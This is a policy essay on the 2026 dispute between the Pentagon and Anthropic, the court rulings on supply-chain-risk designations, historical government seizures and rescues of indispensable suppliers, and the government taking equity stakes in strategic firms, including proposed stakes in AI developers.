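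According to news reports that Lin cites, the White House budget office was preparing procedures for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services only weeks earlier. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so even the department that had called Anthropic a risk had not fully excluded it. One person told the BBC that Pentagon employees used Claude tools, including Mythos, "throughout the whole period of the controversy". Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May, citing its ability to find and patch vulnerabilities.

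This cooperation has continued. In early December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made Mythos 5.2 available to approved US public-sector cybersecurity teams on Amazon's government cloud. Participants in an earlier trial reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in four months, though Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many have been fixed. Booz Allen, a government contractor, says one analyst used an earlier version to review eight working systems in 12 days. Reviews of that size used to take a larger team several months.

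When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". That answer leaves room for other uses and is narrower than the October statement.

Mythos is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the dispute. Officials who were angry with Anthropic kept working with it on a product they badly wanted, which suggests that the lack of a substitute matters a great deal. But defensive cybersecurity falls outside the two prohibited uses, so the government could use Mythos without settling the argument about terms. Anthropic also made this easier by committing substantial resources to national security customers at no charge.

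### What the courts decided about supplier restrictions

The two lawsuits produced opposite results because they concerned different statutes. On 27 August Lin struck down the designation under section 3252, reasoning that a supplier that openly negotiates limits on its product, and enforces them in good faith, is not an adversary intent on sabotage. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, but not that it could penalize Anthropic so broadly for refusing its terms.

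The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. According to the National Law Review, the 2018 procurement law covers a risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law applies to what a supplier does, whatever its motive.

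Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the sabotage mentioned beside it in the statute. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. The National Law Review's summary says the problem could spread beyond AI, for example to a software company that can suspend access when a customer doesn't pay.

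The D.C. Circuit's ruling weakens the protection a developer can expect from dependence. Daily use of a product makes an accusation of sabotage hard to sustain under section 3252, but the 2018 law, as the majority reads it, does not require that accusation. Under that reading, the government can exclude a developer with good motives and an excellent product because of the restrictions the developer trains into its model.

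Military need also counted in the government's favour on 8 April, when the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges' comparison of the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon "secures vital AI technology" during a war. Judges may become less willing to overrule officials' choice of supplier as AI becomes more important to the military.

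The September ruling also allowed the Pentagon to make a "clean break" instead of examining each system that used Claude. With SpaceX, a contract-by-contract examination revealed how much the government stood to lose. An official who doesn't have to do such an examination can exclude a supplier without learning what the government would lose.

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the whole federal government, and Lin's decision against the broader restrictions still stands, according to MeriTalk. Contractors may struggle to tell where defence work ends, especially when their staff use one accounting or personnel system for everything.

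On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The two sides had not announced a settlement by the end of November.

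### Did dependence, substitutes or politics decide the outcome?

Dependence clearly delayed the exclusion. Trump's order gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months while others stopped at once, and the heaviest user took the longest to stop. Slow bureaucracy may explain some of the 220 days, but not why the president built a delay into an order that otherwise took effect immediately. The delay did little for Anthropic because it earned hardly any of its revenue from the Pentagon. It did give the two sides more time to reach a deal, but they didn't use it.

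Dependence probably also provoked Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic. He would have had no need to threaten a supplier he could easily do without, and the law he chose, the Defense Production Act, is meant for things the country's defence requires. He never carried out the threat. Perhaps his lawyers doubted that the act could remove usage restrictions, or perhaps officials expected the other companies to be good enough. The phase-out also gave officials much of what an order would have provided, since Anthropic kept supplying Claude during the opening months of the war. They went without the two prohibited uses, but they avoided a court ruling on how far the act reaches.

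Officials thought they could exclude Anthropic because other models were available. OpenAI's agreement arrived so quickly that officials must have been negotiating it before Anthropic's deadline, and by the autumn the Pentagon could choose among several suppliers. But the availability of substitutes does not explain why the department wanted to stop using a product it admired, or why it started the day before a war, when replacements were not yet working in Maven.

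Politics is harder to separate from the contract dispute. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin concluded that they wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit majority found instead that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute. It noted that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits on AI.

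OpenAI's contract might help explain why the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI says its work for the Pentagon excludes mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those limits restrict the Pentagon as much as Anthropic's would have, the terms cannot explain why it treated the two companies differently. Amodei, however, told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". In the same memo, he blamed Anthropic's treatment partly on its failure to support Trump. These claims are in tension, because if OpenAI's safeguards were empty, it had conceded what Anthropic would not, which gave the Pentagon a reason to prefer OpenAI that had nothing to do with Trump.

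The breadth of the government's measures is better evidence of a political motive. A dispute about autonomous weapons could lead the Pentagon to change suppliers, but it is no reason for the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates mortgage finance, to stop using Claude, or for Hegseth to forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated business. As Lin said, those measures look like punishment.

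Political anger alone would not explain the later months. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described an administration "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic. Trump met Amodei twice in the week before 5 October and called him "great" and "fantastic", but the Pentagon then confirmed that it had finished removing Claude. By then the Pentagon had other suppliers and a court ruling in its favour, so it had little reason to return to a company that still refused its terms.

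Most likely, the argument over terms started the dispute and political anger widened the penalty. Because rivals were available, officials were probably willing to accept the drawbacks of excluding Anthropic, and dependence determined how long the exclusion took. Several kinds of evidence could test this account. The Pentagon's tests of the replacement models would show how much performance it gave up. Internal advice on the Defense Production Act would show whether officials dropped that threat because of the law or because they no longer needed it. If a company friendly with Trump insisted on the same two prohibitions, its treatment would help separate the effect of politics from the effect of the terms.

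A dispute over Mythos would be even more revealing. If Anthropic prohibited a use the government wanted, and no rival had a comparable model, officials would have to accept the restriction, force the company to lift it, or give up the capability. With Claude, they could avoid that choice by switching to another supplier.

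## Did earlier governments leave alone the firms they could not do without?

The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because other companies sold comparable models. In earlier crises, governments depended on railways, factories and engineers that nobody could replace in time. In six cases from the United States and Britain where such a supplier was in trouble, the government intervened. American presidents seized railways, mines, factories and steel mills, Britain bought two manufacturers that had run short of money, and Congress rescued Lockheed with a loan guarantee.

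### Strikes and congestion

In 1917 about 2,900 companies owned or controlled the railways that carried American troops and munitions, and no other form of transport could have moved so much freight. The companies' executives formed a committee to run the lines as a single system. Wilson (1917), in *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems*, praised their patriotism but said it wasn't enough, because sending each train by the best route took income away from some railways and the committee had no power to compensate them. A National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, *Transportation*, adds that the railways were short of workers and facing a strike threat, and that their cooperation may have broken antitrust law.

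By the end of 1917, the eastern lines held about 180,000 more loaded cars than normal (McAdoo, 1918, *Report to the President*). The railways' regulator had proposed to Congress the milder remedy of suspending the antitrust restrictions and lending the companies money. Wilson instead took control of the railways on 28 December, under a power Congress had granted the year before, and put his Treasury Secretary, William McAdoo, in charge.

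The owners did fairly well. The Federal Control Act (U.S. Congress, 1918) let the president guarantee each company up to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government also had to return the property in substantially as good repair as it found it. The government gave the railways back on 1 March 1920, as the National Archives' *Records of the United States Railroad Administration* shows. Time later reported an official estimate that the government had spent $1.12 billion more than it took in over 26 months. Guaranteeing the companies' earnings for another six months cost $536 million, and the railways claimed $768 million more for poor maintenance.

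McAdoo reported that the backlog of loaded railroad cars had cleared by September 1918. He was judging his own work, and the end of an unusually severe winter must have helped. Still, the takeover didn't cause the collapse in service that the deterrence argument implies.

During the Second World War, the threat to supply usually came from strikes. Franklin Roosevelt seized dozens of businesses in labour disputes, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. When nearly 500,000 coal miners stopped work in 1943, he ordered the government to take over the mines. The miners won most of their demands and went back to work, and the government returned the mines to their operators. In June, Congress overrode Roosevelt's veto to give him wider powers to seize plants threatened by strikes.

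The most famous of these seizures was of Montgomery Ward, a retailer that the war effort could probably have done without. Its chief executive, Sewell Avery, refused to sign a labour contract despite orders from the War Labor Board, and in April 1944 soldiers carried him out of his Chicago office. Avery argued that the seizure was illegal because the company sold consumer goods, although it also supplied farmers and the army. Sixty per cent of Americans polled disapproved of the seizure, and the government returned the business about two weeks later. It seized the company again in December after another dispute and kept control until October 1945.

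Harry Truman tried something similar in 1952, during the Korean War. The steelworkers' union had called a national strike for 9 April, and there was no other source of steel on that scale. Hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills. The order, reproduced in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), called steel "indispensable" to weapons, atomic energy and the economy. Truman's lawyers used the country's dependence on the mills to justify seizing them.

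The Defense Production Act still contained a requisition power at the time, but the government chose not to use it, calling the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. On 2 June, 55 days after Truman's order, the Court ruled that a president couldn't seize the mills without authority from Congress. Justice William Douglas added in a separate opinion that the government must compensate owners even if it holds a plant for only a week, and that because only Congress can raise the money, only Congress can authorize the seizure. A president who seized an AI developer without a statute would face the same objection.

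The workers then went on strike for 53 days. Arms production suffered, but the war continued. Truman had said a stoppage would immediately endanger national defence, so he probably overestimated how soon the country would feel the loss. Officials who fear losing an AI service could make the same mistake, which would make them more likely to intervene.

### Suppliers short of money

By 1971 Rolls-Royce was Britain's only large maker of aircraft engines. It had agreed to develop a new engine, the RB211, for Lockheed's TriStar airliner at a price that turned out to be far too low. On 4 February it went into receivership, which put an outside accountant in charge of its assets for its creditors. American manufacturers could have sold Britain engines for future aircraft, but the armed forces needed parts and repairs for the Rolls-Royce engines they already had.

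Edward Heath's Conservative government had come to office promising not to rescue failing companies, but when Rolls-Royce went into receivership, it immediately announced that it would buy the parts that mattered to defence, airlines and joint projects with other countries. A new state company bought those assets from the receiver, and the car business became a separate company. Shareholders kept their shares in the failed company, which were worth whatever remained after it had paid its creditors. The state kept the engine business until 1987.

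Lockheed was in trouble for related reasons. It had lost money on military contracts, and now its airliner had no engine. It was also the largest American defence contractor and made the Navy's submarine-launched missiles. Its banks would not lend it more without government backing, and the British would not continue the RB211 engine without some assurance that Lockheed would survive to buy it. In August 1971 Congress authorized guarantees for up to $250 million in bank loans, with the Senate approving the bill by a single vote.

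The guarantee left Lockheed's owners and managers in place, but the company could not pay dividends on its ordinary shares while it owed money on the guaranteed loans. The board that administered the guarantee also had to require management changes if it concluded that the company could not borrow because it had been managed imprudently. Lockheed repaid the loans, and the guarantee ended in 1977 without the government covering any losses.

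Lockheed's rescue shows that a government can protect an essential supplier without owning it, but defence may have had little to do with the decision. The money was for a civilian airliner, and supporters of the bill talked a great deal about jobs. Opponents argued that a bankruptcy court could have kept the military production lines running, in which case the government could have let Lockheed fail and still received its missiles.

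Sheffield Forgemasters was in much less financial trouble. *Acquisition of Sheffield Forgemasters* (2021), from Britain's Ministry of Defence, calls it the only available manufacturer able to make certain large, high-quality steel castings and forgings for defence programmes. The company wasn't bankrupt, but it lost £16,000 after tax in 2019 even though its revenue rose to £79.3 million, according to Civil Service World's *MoD moves to nationalise one-of-a-kind steel firm*.

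The ministry bought all the shares in Sheffield Forgemasters for £2.56 million, took on the company's debt and planned to invest up to £400 million over ten years. A government spending that much on a company's equipment has a reason to want the shares too, because private owners would otherwise keep the resulting increase in value. Sheffield Forgemasters' *change of ownership* (2021) says the major shareholders had agreed to sell, so this was not a seizure. Bond's *Announcement* (2021) told employees that the existing executive directors and senior managers would stay. The ministry said it eventually wanted to return the company to private ownership.

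### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the state needed | Substitute | What set off the intervention | Form | Managers and staff | Duration | What owners received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railways, 1917–1920 | Transport for troops and war goods | None on that scale | Congestion, with a labour shortage and a strike threat | Seizure of operational control | Most senior posts survived; company presidents lost their operating role, but many became federal managers | 26 months | Up to their average operating income over three earlier years |
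| US mines and plants, 1943–1945 | Coal and other war production | None for coal; other retailers for Montgomery Ward | Strikes, and Avery's refusal to sign a contract | Seizure of operational control | Managers often stayed; soldiers removed Avery | About two weeks, then ten months, at Montgomery Ward | The return of their businesses, and a right to compensation |
| US steel, 1952 | Steel for weapons | None on that scale | A strike due within hours | Seizure of operational control, which the Supreme Court ended | Company presidents became operating managers; workers stayed until the ruling | 55 days | The return of the mills; dividends could continue |
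| Rolls-Royce, 1971 | Military engines, parts and repairs | Rivals for future engines only | Insolvency | Purchase of assets from the receiver | Most engineers stayed, under a recently appointed chairman | 16 years | Whatever remained after creditors |
| Lockheed, 1971 | Missiles and military aircraft | Possibly production under a bankruptcy court | Near-insolvency | Loan guarantee | Stayed | About six years | Their shares, without dividends during the guaranteed borrowing |
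| Sheffield Forgemasters, 2021 | Large castings and forgings | None available | Lack of money for new equipment | Purchase by agreement | Stayed | Open-ended | £2.56 million |

Governments had depended on most of these companies for years without taking them over. They intervened when a strike, congestion or a lack of money threatened supply, so dependence alone doesn't explain the interventions. Dependence does explain why governments cared so much about the threat, since they did not intervene when many less important companies faced strikes or went bankrupt.

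The argument that dependence deters seizure also assumes that the service would continue if the government left the company alone. If supply is already under threat, a takeover might reduce the disruption. Suppose a strike would stop a third of a year's production, while a takeover would disrupt only a tenth. The takeover would then save almost a quarter of a year's production. The more the government needed the product, the more that saving would be worth.

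Montgomery Ward doesn't fit this pattern very well. Most people could have bought their clothes and tools elsewhere, and Roosevelt was at least as concerned about an employer defying wartime labour rules as about the supply of goods. The episode suggests a government may seize a company to enforce its authority even when it could manage without the product. The public reaction also shows that such a seizure can quickly become a political problem.

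The cause of the trouble seems to have influenced how governments intervened. During strikes, American presidents took temporary control of businesses and expected to give them back. Companies that needed money got a buyer or a guarantor. The same engine helped to ruin both Rolls-Royce and Lockheed, but Lockheed still had banks willing to lend if Washington shared the risk. Rolls-Royce had already collapsed, so there was little left for a guarantee to save. This difference in the companies' condition probably mattered more than any difference between British and American attitudes to state ownership.

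Governments didn't always choose the least intrusive remedy, and having a milder one matters less if leaders don't want to use it. Wilson could have tried relaxing the antitrust laws, and Truman could have sought a court order under the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 to delay the strike. But Truman disliked that law and had vetoed it, and the union had already postponed its strike for more than three months while officials tried to arrange a settlement.

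### Why managers often stayed

In the seizures over labour disputes, presidents usually tried to change as little as possible inside the business. Roosevelt ordered the official in charge of seized carriers to let their managers carry on "to the maximum degree possible". Truman used the same words in *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads* (Truman Library) and in a later railway order of the same name. His steel order also let the managements carry on, and Sawyer then called on the company presidents to serve as the government's operating managers. The companies obeyed under protest while they sued.

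Keeping the managers makes a takeover much less disruptive. A mill can keep its suppliers, work schedules and payroll, and the government doesn't have to find someone who knows how to run a blast furnace. In these cases, being indispensable gave a company little protection, because the state could take control without losing what the company supplied.

But the managers also stayed because they weren't the main obstacle. The railway committee had wanted to coordinate but couldn't, and the steel companies wanted to keep their mills running, though on their own terms. When the chief executive was the obstacle, as at Montgomery Ward, the government removed him first.

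McAdoo also came to doubt that managers could serve the government while working for private owners. He left the railway presidents in charge of operations for the first few months, but on 20 May 1918 he removed them all from that role (Utah Digital Newspapers, *Rail Presidents Removed*). He explained in his report that "no man can serve two masters". Company officers could work for the government only if they gave up their company positions, and many did. He filled regional and district posts with experienced railway managers (Financial History, 2024).

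Nearly nine in ten senior railway posts survived federal control, although some had new occupants. McAdoo claimed that federal control had reduced the number of officers earning at least $5,000 a year from 2,325 to 1,925, but his own table lists another 136 in the regional and central offices, which brings the total to 2,061. Some of the best-paid people took large pay cuts. Private railways had paid up to $100,000 a year, but McAdoo's regional directors got no more than $50,000.

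Ordinary workers had good reason to stay because the government often gave them what they wanted. McAdoo raised the wages of the lowest-paid railway workers by 43 per cent above their 1915 level and introduced a basic eight-hour day. The coal miners won most of their demands under Roosevelt. Truman's steel order let Sawyer set wages and conditions, and Douglas described the seizure as a way "to effect a wage increase".

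A takeover would probably give an AI developer's most valuable employees a reason to leave, because they could lose money or have to do work they opposed. During the Second World War, Congress made it a crime to disrupt seized plants through strikes, but a similar law wouldn't stop researchers from resigning.

Retaining managers therefore reduces disruption when they want the same thing as the government. If an AI developer were about to go bankrupt, or foreign spies had broken into its systems, its leaders might be glad to keep working under government control, which could make a takeover quick and fairly smooth. In a dispute over terms like Anthropic's, the managers would be the ones resisting the government, as Avery was.

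### The firms that histories leave out

People choose cases like these six because something dramatic happened, so they are weak evidence that governments usually intervene in companies they can't do without. Ohly (1999), in *Industrialists in olive drab*, wrote nearly 400 pages about the emergency operation of private industries during the Second World War, but it would be much harder to write a history of the essential plants that the government never thought of taking.

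Studying only takeovers can be misleading. Suppose a government has 200 suppliers it can't replace. Twenty of them run into serious trouble, and it takes over 12. It has left the other 188, or 94 per cent, alone. But a historian who studied only the takeovers would find 12 essential companies and might conclude that being essential is dangerous.

It is easy to find indispensable companies that governments have left alone. Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia is the only American shipyard that builds nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and it has remained in private hands for decades. But the Navy is also the only possible buyer for those carriers, so the government has a great deal of influence over the yard without taking it over. The case shows that an indispensable supplier can stay private, but it doesn't show that being indispensable is the reason.

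Seizure also seems to have been unusual during the war. The National WWII Museum mentions 1,200 strikes between December 1941 and late summer 1942. Roosevelt's seizures over the whole war numbered only in the dozens, so most strikes can't have led to one. When Frankfurter looked for precedents for Truman's steel order, he found only three earlier presidential seizures that he considered comparable, all from the second half of 1941. His count leaves out many others because he was looking for seizures without clear authority from Congress.

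To find out whether dependence deters a takeover, a researcher would need to compare essential and replaceable companies that got into the same kind of trouble. Even then, the results would be hard to interpret, because a government might leave both kinds alone, the replaceable ones because it doesn't care whether they survive and the essential ones because a takeover would be too disruptive. Neither decision would appear in the histories unless somebody wrote down the reasons or, as with SpaceX, told reporters about them.

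A small comparison among the railways avoids part of this problem. Soon after the takeover, the government released some short lines and factory railways because it didn't consider them essential, and kept control of the ones it needed. All of these companies had been under the same law in the same war, and within this group, being essential made federal control more likely. But some owners probably didn't want to be released, because federal control came with a guaranteed income.

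The record of seizures also omits threats that worked. If a union and an employer settled because they expected the president to seize the plant, there was no seizure to count. The number of seizures therefore understates how much influence the power to seize plants gave the government. An AI developer might similarly change its terms after a private warning and remain formally independent.

### How far an AI developer resembles a railway

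An AI developer's data centres are the part of its business most like a railway. They stay in one place and could keep running under their existing operators. A government could direct computing capacity to its own work, much as Wilson gave military freight priority over other traffic. But a developer often rents its data centres from a cloud company, so taking over the developer wouldn't necessarily give the government control of the data centres.

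The government could instead influence a developer through a cooperative cloud company, without a takeover. The Cairo Review notes public reports that Amazon's cloud business alerted officials, before the June 2026 restrictions, to a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Cloud companies can see some of what happens on their systems and can cut off access. They also have large businesses of their own to protect and may have little reason to resist officials on a developer's behalf.

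A government could copy a developer's model weights without depriving the developer of them, which was not possible with a steel mill or any of the other historical assets. The company could keep serving its customers, and the government would have the current model without any help from the researchers. That would be less disruptive than even the gentlest railway seizure. But the copy would soon fall behind newer models, while a steel mill can produce useful steel for decades.

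The research staff are the hardest part to compare with the railways. When the government controlled almost the whole railway industry, a manager who disliked government control couldn't simply join a private competitor, but a researcher at a seized AI developer could leave for another developer the same week. Taking over all the leading American developers at once would close off that option, though researchers could still move abroad, start companies or retire. Such a takeover would also leave the government with no independent supplier if its own project went badly.

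Even a government with few legal obstacles to taking over an AI company might worry about the disruption. Beijing has far more power over private companies than Washington does, yet an essay in The Cairo Review predicts that it will steer AI developers instead of taking them over. Chinese policy documents emphasize attracting talented people, paying them better and letting them move between companies and research institutes. The essay argues that a nationalized developer could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing power.

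Rolls-Royce is the closest historical match because much of its value lay in an unfinished and very difficult engineering project, the RB211 engine. The state took over partway through, and the company still got the engine working. Stanley Hooker, one of its most famous engineers, came out of retirement to help, along with some of his former colleagues. The RB211 went into airline service in 1972 and became the basis of a successful family of engines. A state-owned company can evidently do advanced research and keep people whose knowledge is hard to replace.

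However, the government had saved the Rolls-Royce engineers' project from cancellation. The engineers had few comparable employers in Britain, and the state wanted them to build the engine they were already trying to build. An AI developer that ran out of money might be in a similar position. Its researchers could welcome a government that paid for their computing power and left their plans alone. A profitable developer that had refused a military request would be much less like Rolls-Royce.

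Returning an AI developer to its owners would also be harder than returning a railway. Federal control of the railways lasted 26 months, long enough for several generations of AI models. A promise to maintain the tracks and locomotives made sense in 1918, but maintaining an AI developer's equipment wouldn't preserve its position. The government would also have to keep the company's research competitive, and it would be difficult to prove afterwards how well the company would have done on its own.

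The old compensation formula would also work badly. It used a three-year average of operating income, which suits a mature railway. Dubach estimated in early 2026 that Anthropic was using up $3–5 billion in cash a year and that OpenAI had used up about $8 billion in 2025. A formula based on those years could give the owners nothing, even though investors valued the companies at hundreds of billions of dollars. The 1918 act let the president agree a different sum if "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made the usual formula plainly unfair. For an AI developer, almost the whole payment would depend on that exception, and the government and the owners would probably argue over it for years.

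## Does national-champion status keep the state out or bring it in as an owner?

Most of the railways, steel mills and manufacturers that governments took over were facing a crisis at the time. An AI developer whose business is doing well can also seek government support by becoming a national champion, a firm that a government favours because it treats the firm's success as a national interest. Governments tend to want something in return, and since 2025 the Trump administration has often wanted shares in the firm.

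### How a company becomes a national champion

AI companies tell American officials that their success will keep the country ahead of China, make the economy grow and strengthen the armed forces. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, gives examples from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI argued that national security required letting companies train models on copyrighted work. Amodei argued for speeding up American progress because authoritarian states could use AI to gain military dominance. Meta offered its models to national-security agencies, and Google ended its ban on using its AI for weapons and surveillance.

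The US government has supported AI companies with contracts, export policy and help with building data centres. Biden attached conditions to some of that help, such as using renewable energy. Trump dropped the conditions and hosted the announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, at the White House, where OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank gave him credit. Sandler argues in *State Capitalism in America* that earlier programmes mostly set rules under which any company in a sector could compete for support, whereas the Trump administration picks individual companies and behaves like an activist investor.

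The AI Now Institute thinks national-champion status protects the companies that have it. It argues that the race with China brings them government patronage and lets them portray any attempt to regulate them as harmful to the country, so they become "not just too big, but too strategically important, to fail". It notes that opponents of a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill all cited the race with China. That shows the industry finds the argument useful, but Congress rejects technology bills for many reasons, so it's hard to tell how much difference the argument made.

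Officials can also use a company's importance as a reason to control it. Officials who believe that a few companies will decide the contest with China have good reason to care what those companies build, whom they sell to and which military requests they refuse. The institute itself expects the administration to want closer alignment with state interests in return for its support. It also points out that limits on chip exports, which the government justified by the same contest, closed off a huge market to Nvidia and Oracle. Anthropic had argued for American leadership as forcefully as anyone, but in 2026 the government excluded it from defence work and restricted its newest models.

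A government can consider a company too important to fail without needing its shareholders to stay. Rolls-Royce's shareholders lost the engine business when Britain rescued it, while Lockheed's shareholders kept their shares in its rescue.

### Protection from failure, regulation and state ownership

A government protects a company from failure by lending it money, buying its products or guaranteeing its debts. It protects a company from regulation by not passing or enforcing rules. The White House accord of September 2026, for example, called for internal controls and outside audits at AI companies but was voluntary. A government protects a company from state ownership by leaving the shares, and the decisions that go with them, in private hands.

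A company can easily get government rescues and light regulation without avoiding state ownership. Taxpayers who rescue a company may want a share of its later profits, and so may voters who see a lightly regulated company making a fortune. State ownership can make regulation even less likely. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2 per cent stake in a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial incentive to help the company grow. An executive might reasonably accept the state as a small shareholder to keep regulators away.

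Officials can become protective of an industry without owning shares in it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes under constant pressure to protect the companies it regulates. Kahn later ran the agency that controlled American airline routes and fares, and concluded that only abolishing the agency would solve the problem.

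### Intel, MP Materials and U.S. Steel

Three deals from 2025 show what the US government asks of companies it considers strategically important. They involved Intel, which makes computer chips; MP Materials, which mines and processes rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets; and U.S. Steel, which Japan's Nippon Steel bought that year. The terms in the table come from Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) and press release, a securities filing by MP Materials (2025), the Payne Institute's *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*, Magnetics Magazine, and accounts of the steel deal by the law firm Cravath and S&P Global.

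| | Intel | MP Materials | U.S. Steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | 9.9%, or 433.3 million shares, plus a warrant to buy about 5% more if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry (contract chipmaking) business | Preferred stock and a warrant that would together amount to 15% if converted and exercised | One "golden share" that the government can't sell and that has no economic value |
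| Price | $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share | $400 million, convertible into ordinary shares at $30.03 each | Nothing; the share was a condition of approving the takeover |
| Voting rights | No board seat; must vote with the board, with three exceptions | Conversion would give the Pentagon common stock, which ordinarily carries votes | One independent director; certain decisions need the president's written consent |
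| Stated reason | Securing leading-edge chipmaking in the United States | Building a domestic supply of magnets, which China dominates | Keeping American steel plants running for national security |

Intel had already been awarded $8.9 billion in government grants, but in August 2025 the administration made it give up shares to receive the money. According to eNCA's *Trump, Intel announce deal giving US a 10% stake in chipmaker*, Trump recalled telling the company, "I think you should pay us 10 percent of your company." He then announced that the United States "fully owns and controls" a tenth of Intel and had paid nothing for it. Intel described the government as a passive owner, which is accurate on paper. In return for the shares, the government also dropped its rights to reclaim part of an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in the resulting profits.

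Because the government must vote with the board, Intel's managers gain a large block of votes against other shareholders. The exceptions matter more for a company that might quarrel with the state. The government can vote as it likes on any proposal that would break the agreement, stop Intel from meeting its obligations, or end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. If an AI developer accepted the same terms and its shareholders voted on whether to give up military work, the government could vote against giving it up. But with a tenth of the votes it would often lose, and managers usually make such decisions without asking shareholders.

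The warrant gives the government more influence over what Intel does. Malay Mail (2026) reported in May that the government's holding was worth more than $50 billion. If that figure covers all 433.3 million shares, each was worth about $115. The warrant would let the government buy 240 million more at $20 each, which at that share price would transfer roughly $23 billion from the other shareholders. Intel therefore has a strong reason to keep its foundry business, even though the government has no seat on its board.

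The Pentagon protected MP Materials almost completely from failure. It promised to buy 7,000 tonnes of magnets a year for ten years, guaranteed a minimum price for the company's main rare-earth products over the same period, and agreed to lend it $150 million. A company that depends on one institution as customer, lender and guarantor is unlikely to defy that institution, whatever voting rights the institution holds. Sandler notes that the Pentagon used the Defense Production Act to buy into the company. The government can therefore use the act to buy a stake in a company with the company's agreement.

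The government got the most control from its smallest stake. Trump's *Letter of November 20, 2025* to U.S. Steel says that national security depends on the company's continued operation and that the golden share lets him oversee the company and keep its American plants running. The R Street Institute reports that the administration has already used the share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. According to PublicSource, Trump or his designee holds these powers while he is president, and they then pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments. Nippon Steel owns the business and bears its losses, but it can't close a plant just because it loses money.

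The owners agreed to each of these deals, so none was a seizure. But each company needed something the government could withhold, whether grant money, investment or permission for a merger. A national champion that needs nothing from the state can refuse such a deal much more easily.

State shareholdings don't always lead to full control. During the 2008–09 financial crisis, the US government took a large stake in General Motors and later sold it at a loss of roughly $10 billion, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). Trump has talked about selling the government's Intel shares gradually. But he told Fortune in May 2026 that he "should have asked for more", and within weeks he was talking about stakes in AI companies.

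### The proposals of 2026

Sam Altman had been promoting a public stake to the administration for about a year, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). On 1 June, Senator Bernie Sanders published a much more radical version, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The Cato Institute (2026) explains that the government would then use its voting shares and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful and promote ones it considered beneficial. Because the companies would have no choice, this would come close to seizure, even if their managers stayed.

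Four days later Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take a stake. Lichtenberg describes growing hostility to AI among Trump's supporters. Steve Bannon's podcast had been attacking the companies over copyright, job losses and the power of a few unelected technologists. Bannon and Sanders agree on little else, so public ownership of AI may have support well beyond the socialist left.

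The statement surprised some of the companies. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, several unnamed sources guessed that Altman had given Trump the idea to insulate OpenAI further. "It's hard to fail when the government is attached to you," one said. Another said their side of the industry did not endorse the model. The sources may have been rivals with a reason to make OpenAI look needy, but their theory is plausible because a company might well give up some independence for protection from failure.

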